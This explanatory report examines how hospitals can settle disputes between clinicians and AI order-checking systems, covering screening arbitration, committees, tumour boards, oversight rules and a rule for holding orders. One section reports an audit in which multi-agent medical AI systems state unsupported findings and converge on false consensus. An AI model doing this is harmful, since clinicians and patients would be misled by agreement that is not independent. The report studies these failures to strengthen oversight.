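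The arbitrators were good at rejecting false alarms. The AI system recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it in 2,307 of these cases (74%). But they also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, about one for every 25 false alarms they removed. Before arbitration, the combination with AI flagged about a third of the cancers that later caused symptoms between screenings or appeared at the next one. After arbitration, it flagged less than a tenth, so most of the AI system's advantage in finding cancers early disappeared.

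Some of the 93 decisions were understandable. Among the 84 women whose cancer had a known location, the AI system marked only the cancer in 24 cases and only wrong places in 36. The arbitrators could see its marks but not its confidence. In many cases they also had earlier mammograms, which the AI system did not use, and they may have dismissed a mark because nothing had changed. Warren and colleagues suggest showing confidence for each mark and telling mammogram readers which patients turned out to have cancer. Reviewers of medical orders would benefit from similar feedback, especially about the AI recommendations they rejected.

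Screening trials do not settle whether radiologists should see the AI result before making their own assessment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists had the AI system's help while they read. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

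Arbitration in screening is a less reliable guide to reviewing medical orders. Screening readers decide only whether to recall the woman, and they all see the same image. The reviewer of an order has to choose among drugs, doses and times, and the right choice may depend on something only the nurse has noticed, such as a catheter. Most women who attend screening are well enough to wait for a consensus meeting, but an order may be for a patient in shock who needs treatment immediately. A mistaken order can also harm the patient more directly than a mistaken recall, which leads to anxiety and more tests.

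It is also harder to find out afterwards who was right. A woman's later records show whether she had cancer, regardless of what the arbitrators decided. If Dr Parker's reviewer orders anticoagulants and the patient has no further clot, the drug may have prevented one, or the patient might not have had one anyway. A hospital would have to compare many similar patients, or run a trial, to learn whether its senior reviewers' decisions were better than the orders they replaced.

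## Committee review when neither the clinician nor the AI system is sure

Dr Parker's senior reviewer might reread the scan, examine the patient and still not know whether to give anticoagulants. If PE-TER's confidence is also low, this is a case of mutual uncertainty, in which neither the clinician nor the AI system is confident of the right order. Under the graded procedure, a committee reviews such a dispute if a mistake could cause death or permanent harm.

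A clinician and an AI system can also agree when both are unsure. In the graded procedure's example, a clinician with low confidence is right 70% of the time, and an AI system with low confidence is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 54% of yes-or-no questions, and both are wrong in 22% of those agreements. So for the most dangerous orders, the software should also refer cases to the committee where both sides agree but neither is confident, or where the AI system abstains and the clinician is unsure.

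### Why both sides are unsure

Sometimes the clinician and the AI system are both unsure because a fact is missing. A committee would lack the same fact, so a telephone call or a further test is better than a meeting if the answer will arrive in time. A committee is useful only if the test itself is dangerous, such as a biopsy in a patient who bleeds easily.

In other cases, the AI system is unsure because the patient is unlike those it learned from. This uncertainty is also epistemic, but another blood test won't remove it. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, reports that University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's widely used sepsis model on their own patients. The model had a 63% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported a much higher figure. A committee can help here if a member has treated similar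 patients, although a call to that one specialist may be enough.

Finally, the evidence may be balanced between two options, as it is for some small clots in the lung. Part of this uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and more evidence wouldn't remove it. A committee can check that nobody has overlooked a relevant trial or a third option. If the evidence is still balanced, the patient's preference should decide, because a majority vote doesn't make one treatment better than the other. *A framework for assessing reasoning about controversial end-of-life clinical decisions* (Fedyk, Fairman and colleagues, 2022) ranks informed patient preferences first, followed by standards of care, safety concerns, hospital policy and clinicians' personal beliefs. It makes an exception for treatments that have no plausible benefit.

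A cautious trial of treatment is another option if the treatment acts quickly, staff can measure its effect, and they can stop it before it does lasting harm. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient with low blood pressure needs fluid can give a small amount and measure the pressure again. A trial works badly for anticoagulants, because staff can't tell whether the drug has prevented a clot in a given patient.

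### Committees that decide cases and committees that set rules

Only some hospital committees can decide what an individual patient should receive. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary between hospitals.

| Committee | Usual members | Quorum | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour board | Surgeon, cancer physicians, radiologist, pathologist | The specialties relevant to the cancer | Up to a week |
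| Ethics consultation | One or more trained consultants, often including a doctor, nurse or social worker | Often none | Hours to a few days |
| Urgent panel | Two or three specialists and a pharmacist | Every specialty the question requires | Minutes to hours |
| Drug and therapeutics committee | Doctors, pharmacists, nurses, managers | Usually a majority | Weeks to months |
| AI oversight committee | Clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists | Usually a majority | Weeks to months |

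The first three committees advise on individual patients. A tumour board discusses how to treat a patient's cancer. An ethics consultation suits disputes about values, such as whether to continue a treatment that a dying patient might not have wanted, but is poorly suited to a dispute about a dose. An urgent panel meets by telephone or video. Some hospitals already have such a panel for dangerous lung clots, called a pulmonary embolism response team. A later section covers a proposal for standing panels.

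A drug and therapeutics committee chooses which drugs a hospital stocks and writes rules for their use. It could require a clotting test within a few days whenever a patient on warfarin starts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but it can't help a doctor who has to decide right away. It should also hear about recurring disputes.

An AI oversight committee approves AI tools, sets their thresholds and reviews their errors. The one at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts includes clinicians, IT and legal staff, risk managers, ethicists and staff who work on health equity, according to Cheney, an editor at HealthLeaders. Such committees are common but often lack basic information they need to review errors, such as which tools are in use. Davis cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of American health systems had an AI steering committee, 59% had a formal process for evaluating new tools, and only 10%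 had an automated inventory of the tools in use.

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, gives each algorithm a clinical owner and a technical owner, and runs it silently before letting it influence care. A hospital could use a silent period to estimate how often a tool would disagree with clinicians, and how many disputes would reach a committee, before any patient has to wait for a committee's decision.

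### What tumour boards change

Most of the evidence on committees that decide cases comes from tumour boards. *Global Practice and Efficiency of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards* (El Saghir, Charara and colleagues, 2015) reports that 86% of 501 cancer specialists outside the United States took part in a board at their own institution, and that most boards met weekly.

Tumour boards often change the treatment plan. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026), a review by Brazilian chest surgeons, describes a weekly board that changed the plan in 40% of lung cancer cases and 26% of oesophageal cancer cases. Doctors followed its recommendations 97% of the time. At a Brazilian cancer centre, the plan changed in 25.7% of 413 cases. In *Optimising head and neck cancer patient management*, Ayub, Qureshi and colleagues report that their board influenced the surgeon's plan in half of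 its cases. *Efficacy of the multidisciplinary tumor board conference in gynecologic oncology* reports lower rates, from 4.8% to 19.8%, in retrospective studies of gynaecological cancers. These rates depend partly on which cases a board sees and on what researchers count as a change.

*The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* describes a study in which a tumor board recommended different surgery for 77 of 149 patients (52%). The board's specialists had also reinterpreted the scans of 45% of the patients and the tissue samples of 29%, which suggests that some of the changes came from these new readings. The changed plans weren't necessarily better, but part of a board's value may lie in rereading scans and tissue samples, which a hospital could arrange for an urgent order without waiting for a meeting.

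The evidence that boards help patients live longer is weaker. In a Scottish study of 13,722 women, breast cancer deaths were 18% lower (plausible range 9% to 26%) after the introduction of multidisciplinary care. At another centre, median survival with inoperable lung cancer rose from 3.2 to 6.6 months. Neither study assigned patients at random, and other parts of their care could have improved over the same years. In the lung cancer study, the share receiving chemotherapy rose from 7% to 23%, which could be how the team helped or part of a wider change in treatment.

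*The impact of tumor board on cancer care* summarises a 2008 review of 16 lung cancer studies that found only weak evidence that boards themselves improved survival, and stronger evidence that they changed treatment. A later German study, *Higher number of multidisciplinary tumor board meetings per case*, matched patients whose cases went to a board with patients whose cases did not. Those with three or more board meetings lived longer than those with none, but the researchers found no significant difference in response to treatment or time to relapse. A patient has to live long enough to have three meetings, which could explain some or all of the survival difference.

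Boards can also overlook the views of some members and the needs of the patient, who is not in the room. In a Brazilian survey of 206 professionals, 21.1% of the physicians and 32.7% of the others said they hesitated to voice their opinions. Collecting each member's view in writing before the discussion would make it harder for a senior colleague to silence the rest. *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion* (Mangel, Kövér and colleagues, 2025) describes a second meeting that the University of Pécs in Hungary added partly to take better account of what patients wanted and could tolerate.

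A committee's advice need not be binding. In France, where doctors must take cancer cases to a team meeting, a physician who departs from the team's decision must give precise arguments for doing so, according to *Assessment of Professional Practices in the Care Pathway of Patients*. The same rule would suit committees that review disputed orders, because the treating doctor may learn something after the meeting that the members didn't know.

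There is little evidence on AI as a participant in tumour boards. The Brazilian review mentions it only as a future aid and cites no study of it. Davis reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, an earlier system for advising on cancer treatment, gave recommendations that physicians at several centres found unsafe, and that it had been trained on invented cases instead of real patients' records. IBM eventually discontinued it. Newer systems are far more capable, so this failure is weak evidence about them.

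### The American Medical Association's resolution

Committees can also review past care that AI has influenced. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a resolution that the physician Matthew Gold put to the American Medical Association's medical staff section in April, recommended regular physician-led meetings, for example weekly or monthly. "Augmented intelligence" is the association's term for AI. At each meeting, physicians would review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last one, and discuss proposed treatments and any delayed effects of earlier care.

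According to the American Medical Association's *Preliminary Report of the Organized Medical Staff Section Reference Committee* (2026), the committee heard strong support for the proposal but removed the meetings from it. The committee didn't want to prescribe a schedule or burden doctors with another meeting, especially since many hospitals already had AI committees. Its revised version asked for physician reviews of all AI recommendations that affect patient care.

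In June, the section sent the resolution to the association's House of Delegates, which sets its policy. A few people there objected that reviewing every AI tool and application might be impractical. The delegates adopted a version that recommends only "physician oversight" of AI tools, according to the American Medical Association's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), whose account of the votes is still preliminary.

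The objection was partly reasonable. If a hospital discharges 500 patients a week and an AI system has checked orders for all of them, the original review would take almost 17 hours a week at two minutes per patient. But the most useful part of the proposal was finding out what happened to patients, and the adopted wording doesn't require that. A hospital could still do it by reviewing every case that went to an urgent panel, every disputed order followed by serious harm, and perhaps 20 undisputed orders chosen at random. That might take two or three hours a month.

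### Why several AI agents are not independent reviewers

Developers have also built multi-agent systems that work like a committee. Several AI agents, often running on the same language model, take roles such as surgeon or radiologist, comment on one another's answers and settle on a final one. A hospital short of specialists might be tempted to use such a system when neither the clinician nor its first AI system is sure.

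Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how six of these systems reached their answers. They first read records of the agents' discussions and identified ten kinds of failure. An AI auditor then looked for these failures in 14,400 runs on medical questions, some of which included images. The table shows some of what it found:

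| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeated an initial view without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent's answer lacked the specialist reasoning its role required | 42.7% |
| The final answer relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent stated a finding that the case did not support | 16.6% |
| Conflicting claims remained unresolved during the discussion | 9.3% |
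| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that mistake, and they all eventually agreed on a wrong answer. In another, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A system asked about a slide of cervical tissue assembled a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

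Discussion among the agents improved accuracy in some tests, but often lowered it when a single model was already doing well. Reliance on roles rose from 35% of summaries in the first round to 69% in the third, although the third round may have contained mainly the questions hardest to settle.

These figures are approximate, because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 auditor-flagged failures they checked. The questions came from standard test sets, so the agents had no patient to examine and no new results to wait for. Even so, the examples are a good reason not to count the agents' agreement as several opinions.

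A simple calculation shows how much the reviewers' independence matters. Suppose three reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. In some cases they judge separately, and in the others they all adopt one reviewer's answer.

| Cases in which all adopt one answer | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 52% | 98% |
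| Half | 85% | 76% | 86% |
| All | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The more AI reviewers copy one another, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. Human committees can have the same problem, but their members have different training, can examine the patient separately, and are accountable for their advice. AI reviewers that share a model are likely to share its gaps in knowledge, and assigning one the role of radiologist doesn't fill those gaps. Using models from different companies and hiding their first answers from one another should help, but it won't protect against an error in the patient's record.

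Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the agents' votes, dissenting reasons and unresolved contradictions alongside the final answer. A committee could use them to find questions it hasn't asked, while counting the whole system as one source of advice.

### A case from referral to recorded decision

Suppose PE-TER recommends the full dose for Dr Parker's patient, but with only 55% confidence, and Dr Parker is 60% sure that monitoring is better. An ultrasound has found no clots in the legs, and the senior reviewer is still undecided. At 4:00 pm the reviewer asks an urgent panel what treatment the patient should receive tonight and requests an answer by 5:30.

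The chair, a chest physician, first decides what to do in the meantime. With the patient's agreement, staff will monitor heart rate and oxygen and call the chair at once if either gets worse. The patient will receive no anticoagulant before 5:30. The chair records this as a decision because it follows Dr Parker's plan.

The panel also needs a haematologist and a pharmacist, neither of whom has treated the patient. If one of them doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the chair calls a named substitute. All three are on the phone by 4:30.

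The panel first gathers the missing facts. A radiologist rereads the scan and confirms a single small clot, and the pharmacist finds a letter showing that the earlier bleed happened while the patient was taking an anticoagulant. The panel then checks the hospital's description of PE-TER and finds that its training data included few patients with both kidney disease and a previous bleed, so the panel gives PE-TER's recommendation little weight.

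The remaining question is how to balance the two risks. The members accept the invented figures used earlier for a full dose, a 1% chance of another clot and a 6% chance of a major bleed, and a 1% chance of a major bleed without it. Each then writes down the chance of another clot without treatment, before hearing the others' estimates:

| Member | Chance of another clot without treatment | Clots prevented per 100 patients | Extra major bleeds per 100 patients | Full dose is better if a clot is worse than a bleed by more than |
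|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 3% | 2 | 5 | 2.5 times |
| Chest physician | 4% | 3 | 5 | 1.7 times |
| Haematologist | 6% | 5 | 5 | 1 time (equally bad) |

Dr Parker and the chair explain the choice to the patient, who considers a clot and a major bleed about equally bad. The patient's answer matters more here than the members' disagreement about the risk. It makes monitoring better on two of the three estimates and no worse on the third. If the patient had considered a clot three times as bad as a major bleed, the full dose would have been better on all three.

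At 5:20 pm the chair enters the decision in the patient's record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No anticoagulant tonight; continue monitoring and repeat the leg ultrasound in a week |
| Reasons | One small clot, clear leg veins, kidney disease, previous bleed on an anticoagulant |
| Patient's view | A clot and a major bleed would be about equally bad |
| AI recommendation | Full dose, 55% confidence; few similar patients in the training data |
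| Dissent | The haematologist would have offered a short course of anticoagulants |
| Reasons to reconsider | Falling oxygen, a faster heart rate, a new clot, or a change in the patient's wishes |
| Responsible doctor | Dr Parker until 8:00 am, then the day physician, who will reassess the patient |

The chair also sends the case to the AI oversight committee. If PE-TER often has low confidence for patients with kidney disease and a previous bleed, that committee could have it abstain for these patients and send the question directly to a specialist.

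## Weighing the harm of delay against the harm of a wrong order

The urgent panel took 80 minutes to decide about Dr Parker's patient, who was stable and closely monitored. A patient in septic shock could die in that time. Any kind of second review can delay care, so a hospital has to decide which disputed orders should wait for review and which should go ahead.

### A rule for holding an order

Suppose a disputed order has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong order does, on average, H more harm than the corrected one. If staff release the order without a review, the expected extra harm is pH.

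If the order is held for review, the patient can be harmed in three ways. First, the reviewer may miss an error. If p is the chance that the order is wrong, H is the harm a wrong order does, and s is the chance that the review corrects a wrong order, missed errors add p(1 − s)H to the expected harm. Second, the patient waits for a time t, which does harm d(t). Third, the reviewer may block a sound order. If the chance of that is f and the harm is B, it adds (1 − p)fB.

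Holding is better when these three add up to less than the harm of releasing the order:

p(1 − s)H + d(t) + (1 − p)fB < pH

Subtracting p(1 − s)H from both sides gives the rule. Hold the order when:

psH > d(t) + (1 − p)fB

The left side is the harm that the review prevents on average, and the right side is the harm that it causes.

Suppose an order has a 15% chance of being wrong, the figure for the earlier order checker's flags, and a half-hour review corrects 80% of wrong orders but blocks 5% of sound ones. On an invented scale, a wrong order causes 100 points of harm and blocking a sound one causes 40. The half-hour wait causes 1 point of harm if the order is routine and 20 if it is urgent.

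| Order | Harm the review prevents | Harm the review causes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (d = 1) | 12 | 1 + 1.7 = 2.7 | Hold |
| Urgent (d = 20) | 12 | 20 + 1.7 = 21.7 | Release |
| Urgent, suspected lethal overdose (d = 20, H = 1,000) | 120 | 20 + 1.7 = 21.7 | Hold |

By the same figures, staff should hold the routine order if the chance of an error is above about 4%, but the urgent one only if it is above about 27%. For the suspected lethal overdose, a 3% chance is enough to hold the order, even though the patient needs treatment quickly.

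H is the average harm of a wrong order, so a hospital shouldn't set it to 1,000, the score for a death, whenever a death is conceivable. A hospital that did so would hold nearly every order. If one in 50 wrong orders of a certain kind would kill the patient, those deaths add only 20 points to H.

### What is hard to estimate

Putting every harm on one scale requires a value judgement about how bad a major bleed is compared with an untreated infection, and the patient may disagree with the hospital's judgement. The rule also assumes that nobody else would catch the error, that staff can't undo the harm once they give the drug, and that reviewing a flag takes no time away from other work, which is false when the pharmacy has a backlog of flags.

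A hospital can estimate p by having experts check a sample of past disputes, and s by giving reviewers old orders with known errors. The estimate of s may be disappointingly low, since the pharmacist at UCSF approved an overdose of 38½ tablets. To estimate f and B, someone has to find out what happened to patients whose orders the reviewer stopped, because a pharmacist who blocks an order may never hear about the outcome.

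The harm of waiting is the hardest to estimate. It barely rises for hours with a simple urinary infection, but climbs from the first minutes when a patient is in shock. For some strokes, doctors normally give clot-dissolving drugs only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. Hospital records can be misleading because staff treat the sickest patients first. Patients who got a drug quickly may therefore die more often than those who waited, even if speed helped them.

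American hospitals already have a rough starting point for judging how long a drug order can wait. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), guidance from the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells them to identify the drugs that staff must give at an exact time. It notes that many other drugs work just as well when given within a much wider window. But the harm of delay also depends on the diagnosis, which a list of drugs leaves out. Delaying trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is usually more dangerous for a patient with Pneumocystis pneumonia than for one with a bladder infection.

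Rough estimates are often good enough. In the example, holding the routine order would still be right even if the harm of waiting were ten times as high. A hospital might therefore only need to sort orders by whether the patient can wait days, hours or minutes, and make careful estimates for orders that fall between those categories.

### The trial of a near hard stop

The Philadelphia trial of the warfarin alert measured the effects of having software hold orders by default. It ran from 9 August 2006 to 13 February 2007, with 985 clinicians in the pop-up group and 986 in the control group.

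According to the window, the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Only clinicians ordering the antibiotic were told to call the pharmacy. Clinicians ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic were told to stop the antibiotic so that the warfarin order could go through.

Clinicians ordered one drug or the other 8,826 times during the study, according to Penn Medicine, and 342 of those orders met the conditions for an alert. In the control group, the researchers counted the alerts that would have appeared.

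| | Pop-up window | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar describe the clinicians with the pop-up window as 88% less likely to reorder the drug, after adjusting for differences between them. The 88% is a reduction in the odds, with a plausible range of 67% to about 95%. Clinicians reordered after 43% of the blocks and after 86% of the control group's hidden alerts, so the window cut reordering by about half. These percentages are based on alerts, and there were almost four alerts for each patient, so we can't tell from them how many patients avoided the combination.

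However, four of the 52 patients in the pop-up group (7.7%) went without a drug they needed, three of them for one to three days. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

If the difference of 43.7 percentage points between the groups held for patients as well as for alerts, the block kept about 23 of the 52 patients off the combination and caused four delays. On this rough calculation, it did more good than harm only if the average delay was less than about six times as bad as the average exposure to both drugs. If the combination caused an extra major bleed in one patient in 20 (an invented figure), the block prevented roughly one bleed. Even that estimate is probably too high, because pharmacists' later calls would have stopped some of the control group's orders too.

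A call to the pharmacy takes minutes, so a patient who waited three days was probably not waiting for a reviewer. More likely, the order disappeared when the window closed and nobody noticed that the patient still needed the drug. Under the rule, the harm came almost entirely from fB, the term for a blocked sound order, rather than from d(t). A list of blocked orders that someone had to clear by the end of each shift might have prevented this, but faster reviewers would not have.

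The exceptions also worked less well than they should have. The fourth patient missed a preventive course of the antibiotic despite the exception for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia. Two of the four delays were of warfarin, and the window gave no instructions for a patient who needed warfarin urgently but couldn't stop the antibiotic, although the clinician could still have called the pharmacy.

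The researchers checked for such delays every month, as the ethics board required. Monthly checks were frequent enough to stop the study but too infrequent to help a patient who had been without a drug for two days. A hospital that blocks orders should check for untreated patients daily.

Most alerts don't have this effect. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that nearly all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patient outcomes found that these improved too. The Philadelphia trial was one exception. Another was a heart surgery study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive courses of antibiotics. In both cases, patients were harmed because a drug was withheld after the software warned about giving it.

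### American rules on review before the first dose

An American hospital isn't free to apply the rule to every order as it likes. CMS expects a pharmacist to review all medication orders before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, "except in emergency situations". The hospital also needs a process for resolving questions with the prescriber, and staff must record the discussion and its outcome. CMS expects staff to resolve these questions "promptly", but its guidance gives no specific time limit.

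The Joint Commission is a private organisation that inspects and accredits hospitals. Its *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* (2026) directs inspectors to ask pharmacy staff how they review orders before the first dose and what evidence they have that they do it. Inspectors also ask how staff settle doubts with the prescriber "or another practitioner responsible for the care of the patient" before dispensing. That wording helps in a dispute because it lets the pharmacist turn to a different doctor.

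The guide's exception for urgent cases belongs to a neighbouring rule, which requires a pharmacist to supervise the preparation and dispensing of drugs "except in urgent situations in which a delay could harm the patient", or when the product doesn't keep for long. The older standards attached a similar exception directly to the pharmacist's review. Wolters Kluwer's *Ten things your Joint Commission surveyor looks for in medication storage practices* (2026) places the review requirement under a general rule that hospitals must follow the law and accepted standards. The Joint Commission's training webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025) told hospitals that the key concepts had not changed.

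The Joint Commission's older advice is more explicit. *Medication Dispensing*, an answer for small rural hospitals last updated in 2023, allows staff to proceed without waiting for a pharmacist if the wait could harm the patient. It also makes an exception where one practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug, as can happen in an emergency department. But it does not allow software to approve a whole class of drugs automatically. On that reading, an AI system's agreement with an order generally can't replace the pharmacist's review.

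For hospitals without a pharmacist at night, a separate rule in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) requires another qualified professional to review orders in the pharmacist's absence. Once a pharmacist is available, they must review all of those orders.

Emergency departments won some of this flexibility by objecting to delays. In 2006, inspectors found that many of them were not following the rule that a pharmacist must review an order before the first dose. The departments replied that waiting for a pharmacist slowed their work and could make care less safe, according to *Changes in requirement for ED medication order review*. From January 2007, an interim rule let pharmacists review such orders up to 48 hours afterwards, as *ED Accreditation Update* reports. A late review can still protect the patient from later doses, but a patient who gets a drug every six hours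 could have received eight doses before a pharmacist reviewed the order.

### Ways to treat the patient during the review

Staff often have better options than holding an order or releasing it unreviewed. They can give the first dose and finish the review before the second, or give a safer substitute during the review. The reviewer can also check the order while the pharmacy prepares the drug.

The table compares the total expected harm of each course of action for the urgent order in the earlier example. In the middle column, the suspected error causes harm slowly, so the first dose accounts for only 5 of the 100 points. In the last column, a single dose could be lethal. The substitute is assumed to cut the harm of the half-hour wait from 20 points to 4. In the last row, the pharmacy needs 25 minutes to prepare the drug anyway, so the review adds only 5 minutes to the wait.

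| Course | Slow harm (H = 100) | Lethal first dose (H = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Release without review | 15.0 | 150.0 |
| Hold for half an hour | 24.7 | 51.7 |
| Give the first dose, review before the second | 5.3 | 151.7 |
| Give a substitute during the review | 8.7 | 35.7 |
| Review while the pharmacy prepares the dose | 8.0 | 35.0 |

Giving the first dose is the best course when harm builds up slowly, but the worst when harm comes quickly. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause either kind of harm. Its effect on warfarin usually develops over several days, so a patient with Pneumocystis pneumonia can safely start it while a specialist and a pharmacist work out the warfarin dose and the clotting tests. The boy at UCSF received the same drug, but the error was the size of the dose, so a review before the second dose would have come too late. The software therefore has to record the suspected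 error as well as the drug.

In an American hospital, a pharmacist would review the order before staff gave a dose, unless one of the exceptions applied. If the pharmacist approved the order but a senior clinician still had to settle part of the dispute, the senior clinician could review it between doses.

A substitute works best when it is acceptable to both sides. For the woman with a urinary infection, that might be cefalexin. A smaller dose of the disputed drug can serve the same purpose. In the earlier paracetamol dispute, the nurse can give the doctor's smaller dose, weigh the child and give more later if the recorded weight turns out to be right. A smaller dose doesn't work when too little is also dangerous, as with an antibiotic for sepsis, and for some illnesses there is no good substitute drug. Staff also need to check any substitute for allergies and interactions, because nobody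 has reviewed that order yet.

Reviewing the order while the dose is being prepared delays the patient least, and it fits the federal guidance as long as the dose stays in the pharmacy until the pharmacist approves it. The risk is that someone in a hurry may mistake a finished dose for an approved one and send it to the ward. The reviewer may also feel some pressure to approve a dose that is already made. The pharmacy could keep such doses on a separate shelf, and its software could block the patient's label from printing until the review is complete.

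For an infusion, the review can continue after treatment has started, because the nurse can stop the pump. How much this helps depends on what is being infused. Noradrenaline wears off within minutes, so stopping it quickly undoes most of an overdose, but fluid that has already reached the lungs is much harder to remove.

### Setting a time limit

A longer review catches more errors, but each extra minute usually catches fewer. Suppose a five-minute look at the urgent order would correct half of wrong orders, ten minutes would correct 60%, and half an hour would correct 80%. If the harm of waiting builds up evenly, at 20 points per half hour, the results are:

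| Length of review | Harm prevented | Harm of waiting | Harm of blocking sound orders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | +2.5 |
| 10 minutes | 9.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 | +0.6 |
| 30 minutes | 12.0 | 20.0 | 1.7 | −9.7 |

Under the rule, staff should release this order if the only available review takes half an hour, but a five-minute review is worth the wait. Urgency is therefore often a reason to shorten a review rather than skip it, and a hospital should decide in advance what a reviewer should check in five minutes. For a drug order, that might be the dose, the patient's weight, kidney function, allergies and the reason for treatment.

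When the time runs out, the reviewer should disregard the minutes already spent and compare the harm of waiting longer with the benefit of checking further. In the example, going from five minutes to ten would prevent another 1.5 points of harm but cause 3.3, so the order should go ahead. The comparison changes if the first five minutes have turned up a reason to think the order is wrong.

Staff should know beforehand what happens if nobody answers. The Shanghai hospital's 30-second limit applied whatever the suspected error. A safer arrangement would depend on how bad the error could be and how long the patient can wait:

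| Suspected error | Patient can wait | Patient can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Treatable | Keep holding, and pass the order to the next reviewer | Release the order with extra monitoring, and finish the review before the next dose |
| Potentially fatal | Keep holding, and pass the order to the next reviewer | Give a substitute or a dose both sides accept, and call a senior clinician to the bedside |

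The disputed order goes through automatically in only one of the four cells. In the United States, that cell would have to be limited to genuine emergencies or disputes in which a pharmacist had already reviewed the order. In the other three cells, a lack of response should never count as approval.

The most difficult case is one where both delay and a wrong order could cause serious harm. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is collapsing and the AI system warns that the ordered dose of a vasopressor is ten times too high. The patient could die from the overdose or from having no vasopressor at all. The doctor can start at a standard low rate, which neither the doctor nor the AI system disputes, while a second person recalculates the dose aloud. That takes perhaps a minute, and the nurse can raise the rate once the dose is agreed.

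Setting the same time limit for reviewing every order would be a mistake. CMS warns against a uniform window for giving scheduled drugs because it could keep nurses from doing the most urgent work first and lead them to work around the rule. A ten-minute review limit for both a laxative and an antibiotic for sepsis would probably cause the same problems. The limit should also run from when the clinician signs the order, rather than when the reviewer opens the message, so that it includes the time the message is unread.

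### Who declares an order urgent

The treating clinician is the obvious person to declare an emergency, because that clinician has seen the patient and may have no time to ask permission. The Joint Commission later adopted this view. Relias Media's *Here's how JCAHO defines compliance* reproduces an older version of its rule, which excused staff from prior review when the delay "would harm the patient", for example after a sudden change in the patient's condition. A later Relias Media article, *What surveyors want to see for review of med orders*, describes an exception for delays that "could" harm the patient. An official quoted there says the practitioner may now define what is urgent and inspectors will accept the decision.

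The decision to delay an order for review should depend on whether the likely harm of waiting is greater than the likely benefit of the review. Asking whether delay "could" or "would" harm the patient is not quite the right test, because almost any delay could, and a clinician can rarely be certain that one would. When an ordered dose is suspected to be lethal, the likely harm of waiting often does not outweigh the benefit of review, however ill the patient is.

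Disputes with an AI system add a conflict of interest, because the clinician who wrote the order can silence the objection by calling the order urgent. A clinician who is sure the order is right will see little wrong with that. The hospital can limit the effect by having an urgent declaration release only one dose, alert the reviewer at once, and leave the dispute open. If the suspected error could be fatal in a single dose, a second person at the bedside would also have to read the dose back and agree to it.

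Anyone involved in the patient's care should be able to ask for a faster review. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse while the doctor is elsewhere, and the AI system can detect a falling blood pressure. Speeding up a review takes some of the reviewer's time but adds little risk. Only the treating clinician should be able to release the drug without a review, because doing so is riskier.

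Many hospital wards keep common drugs in locked cabinets that normally open only after a pharmacist has approved the order. In an emergency, staff can take the drug out before approval. Hospitals call this an override, but "emergency removal" is a clearer name because there may have been no warning to override. Yale New Haven Health's *Safety matters* permits emergency removal when even the short wait for a doctor to enter the order or a pharmacist to verify it would harm the patient. Being able to remove a drug is not a sufficient reason to do so. Staff must also check by hand for allergies, interactions, kidney problems and mistakes in the dose calculation.

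The nurse has to make those checks and has the least time for them. An AI system that has already found a problem could help by showing a short warning on the cabinet's screen, such as "38½ tablets; usual dose is 1". The nurse could then take the drug from the cabinet and still question the dose.

### Detecting misuse

Clinicians who find the review slow will be tempted to call routine orders urgent. Suppose a hospital releases 200 disputed orders a month as urgent, and a fifth of them could have waited. With the figures used earlier, a review would have corrected 12% of those 40 orders, or about five wrong orders a month.

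The first step is to record which order each drug release belongs to. Yale New Haven Health asks staff to link every emergency removal to the doctor's order where possible. For disputed orders, the record should also include the AI system's objection, the reason for the urgency, and when the clinician signed the order, staff released the drug, and the patient received it.

If a doctor declares an antibiotic urgent at 2:00 pm and the nurse gives it at 4:30, there was time to review the order. A long gap is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove misuse of the urgent label, because the drip may have failed or the patient may have been away for a scan. If most "urgent" drugs on a ward take more than an hour to reach patients, the ward has a problem, though it may be a shortage of nurses.

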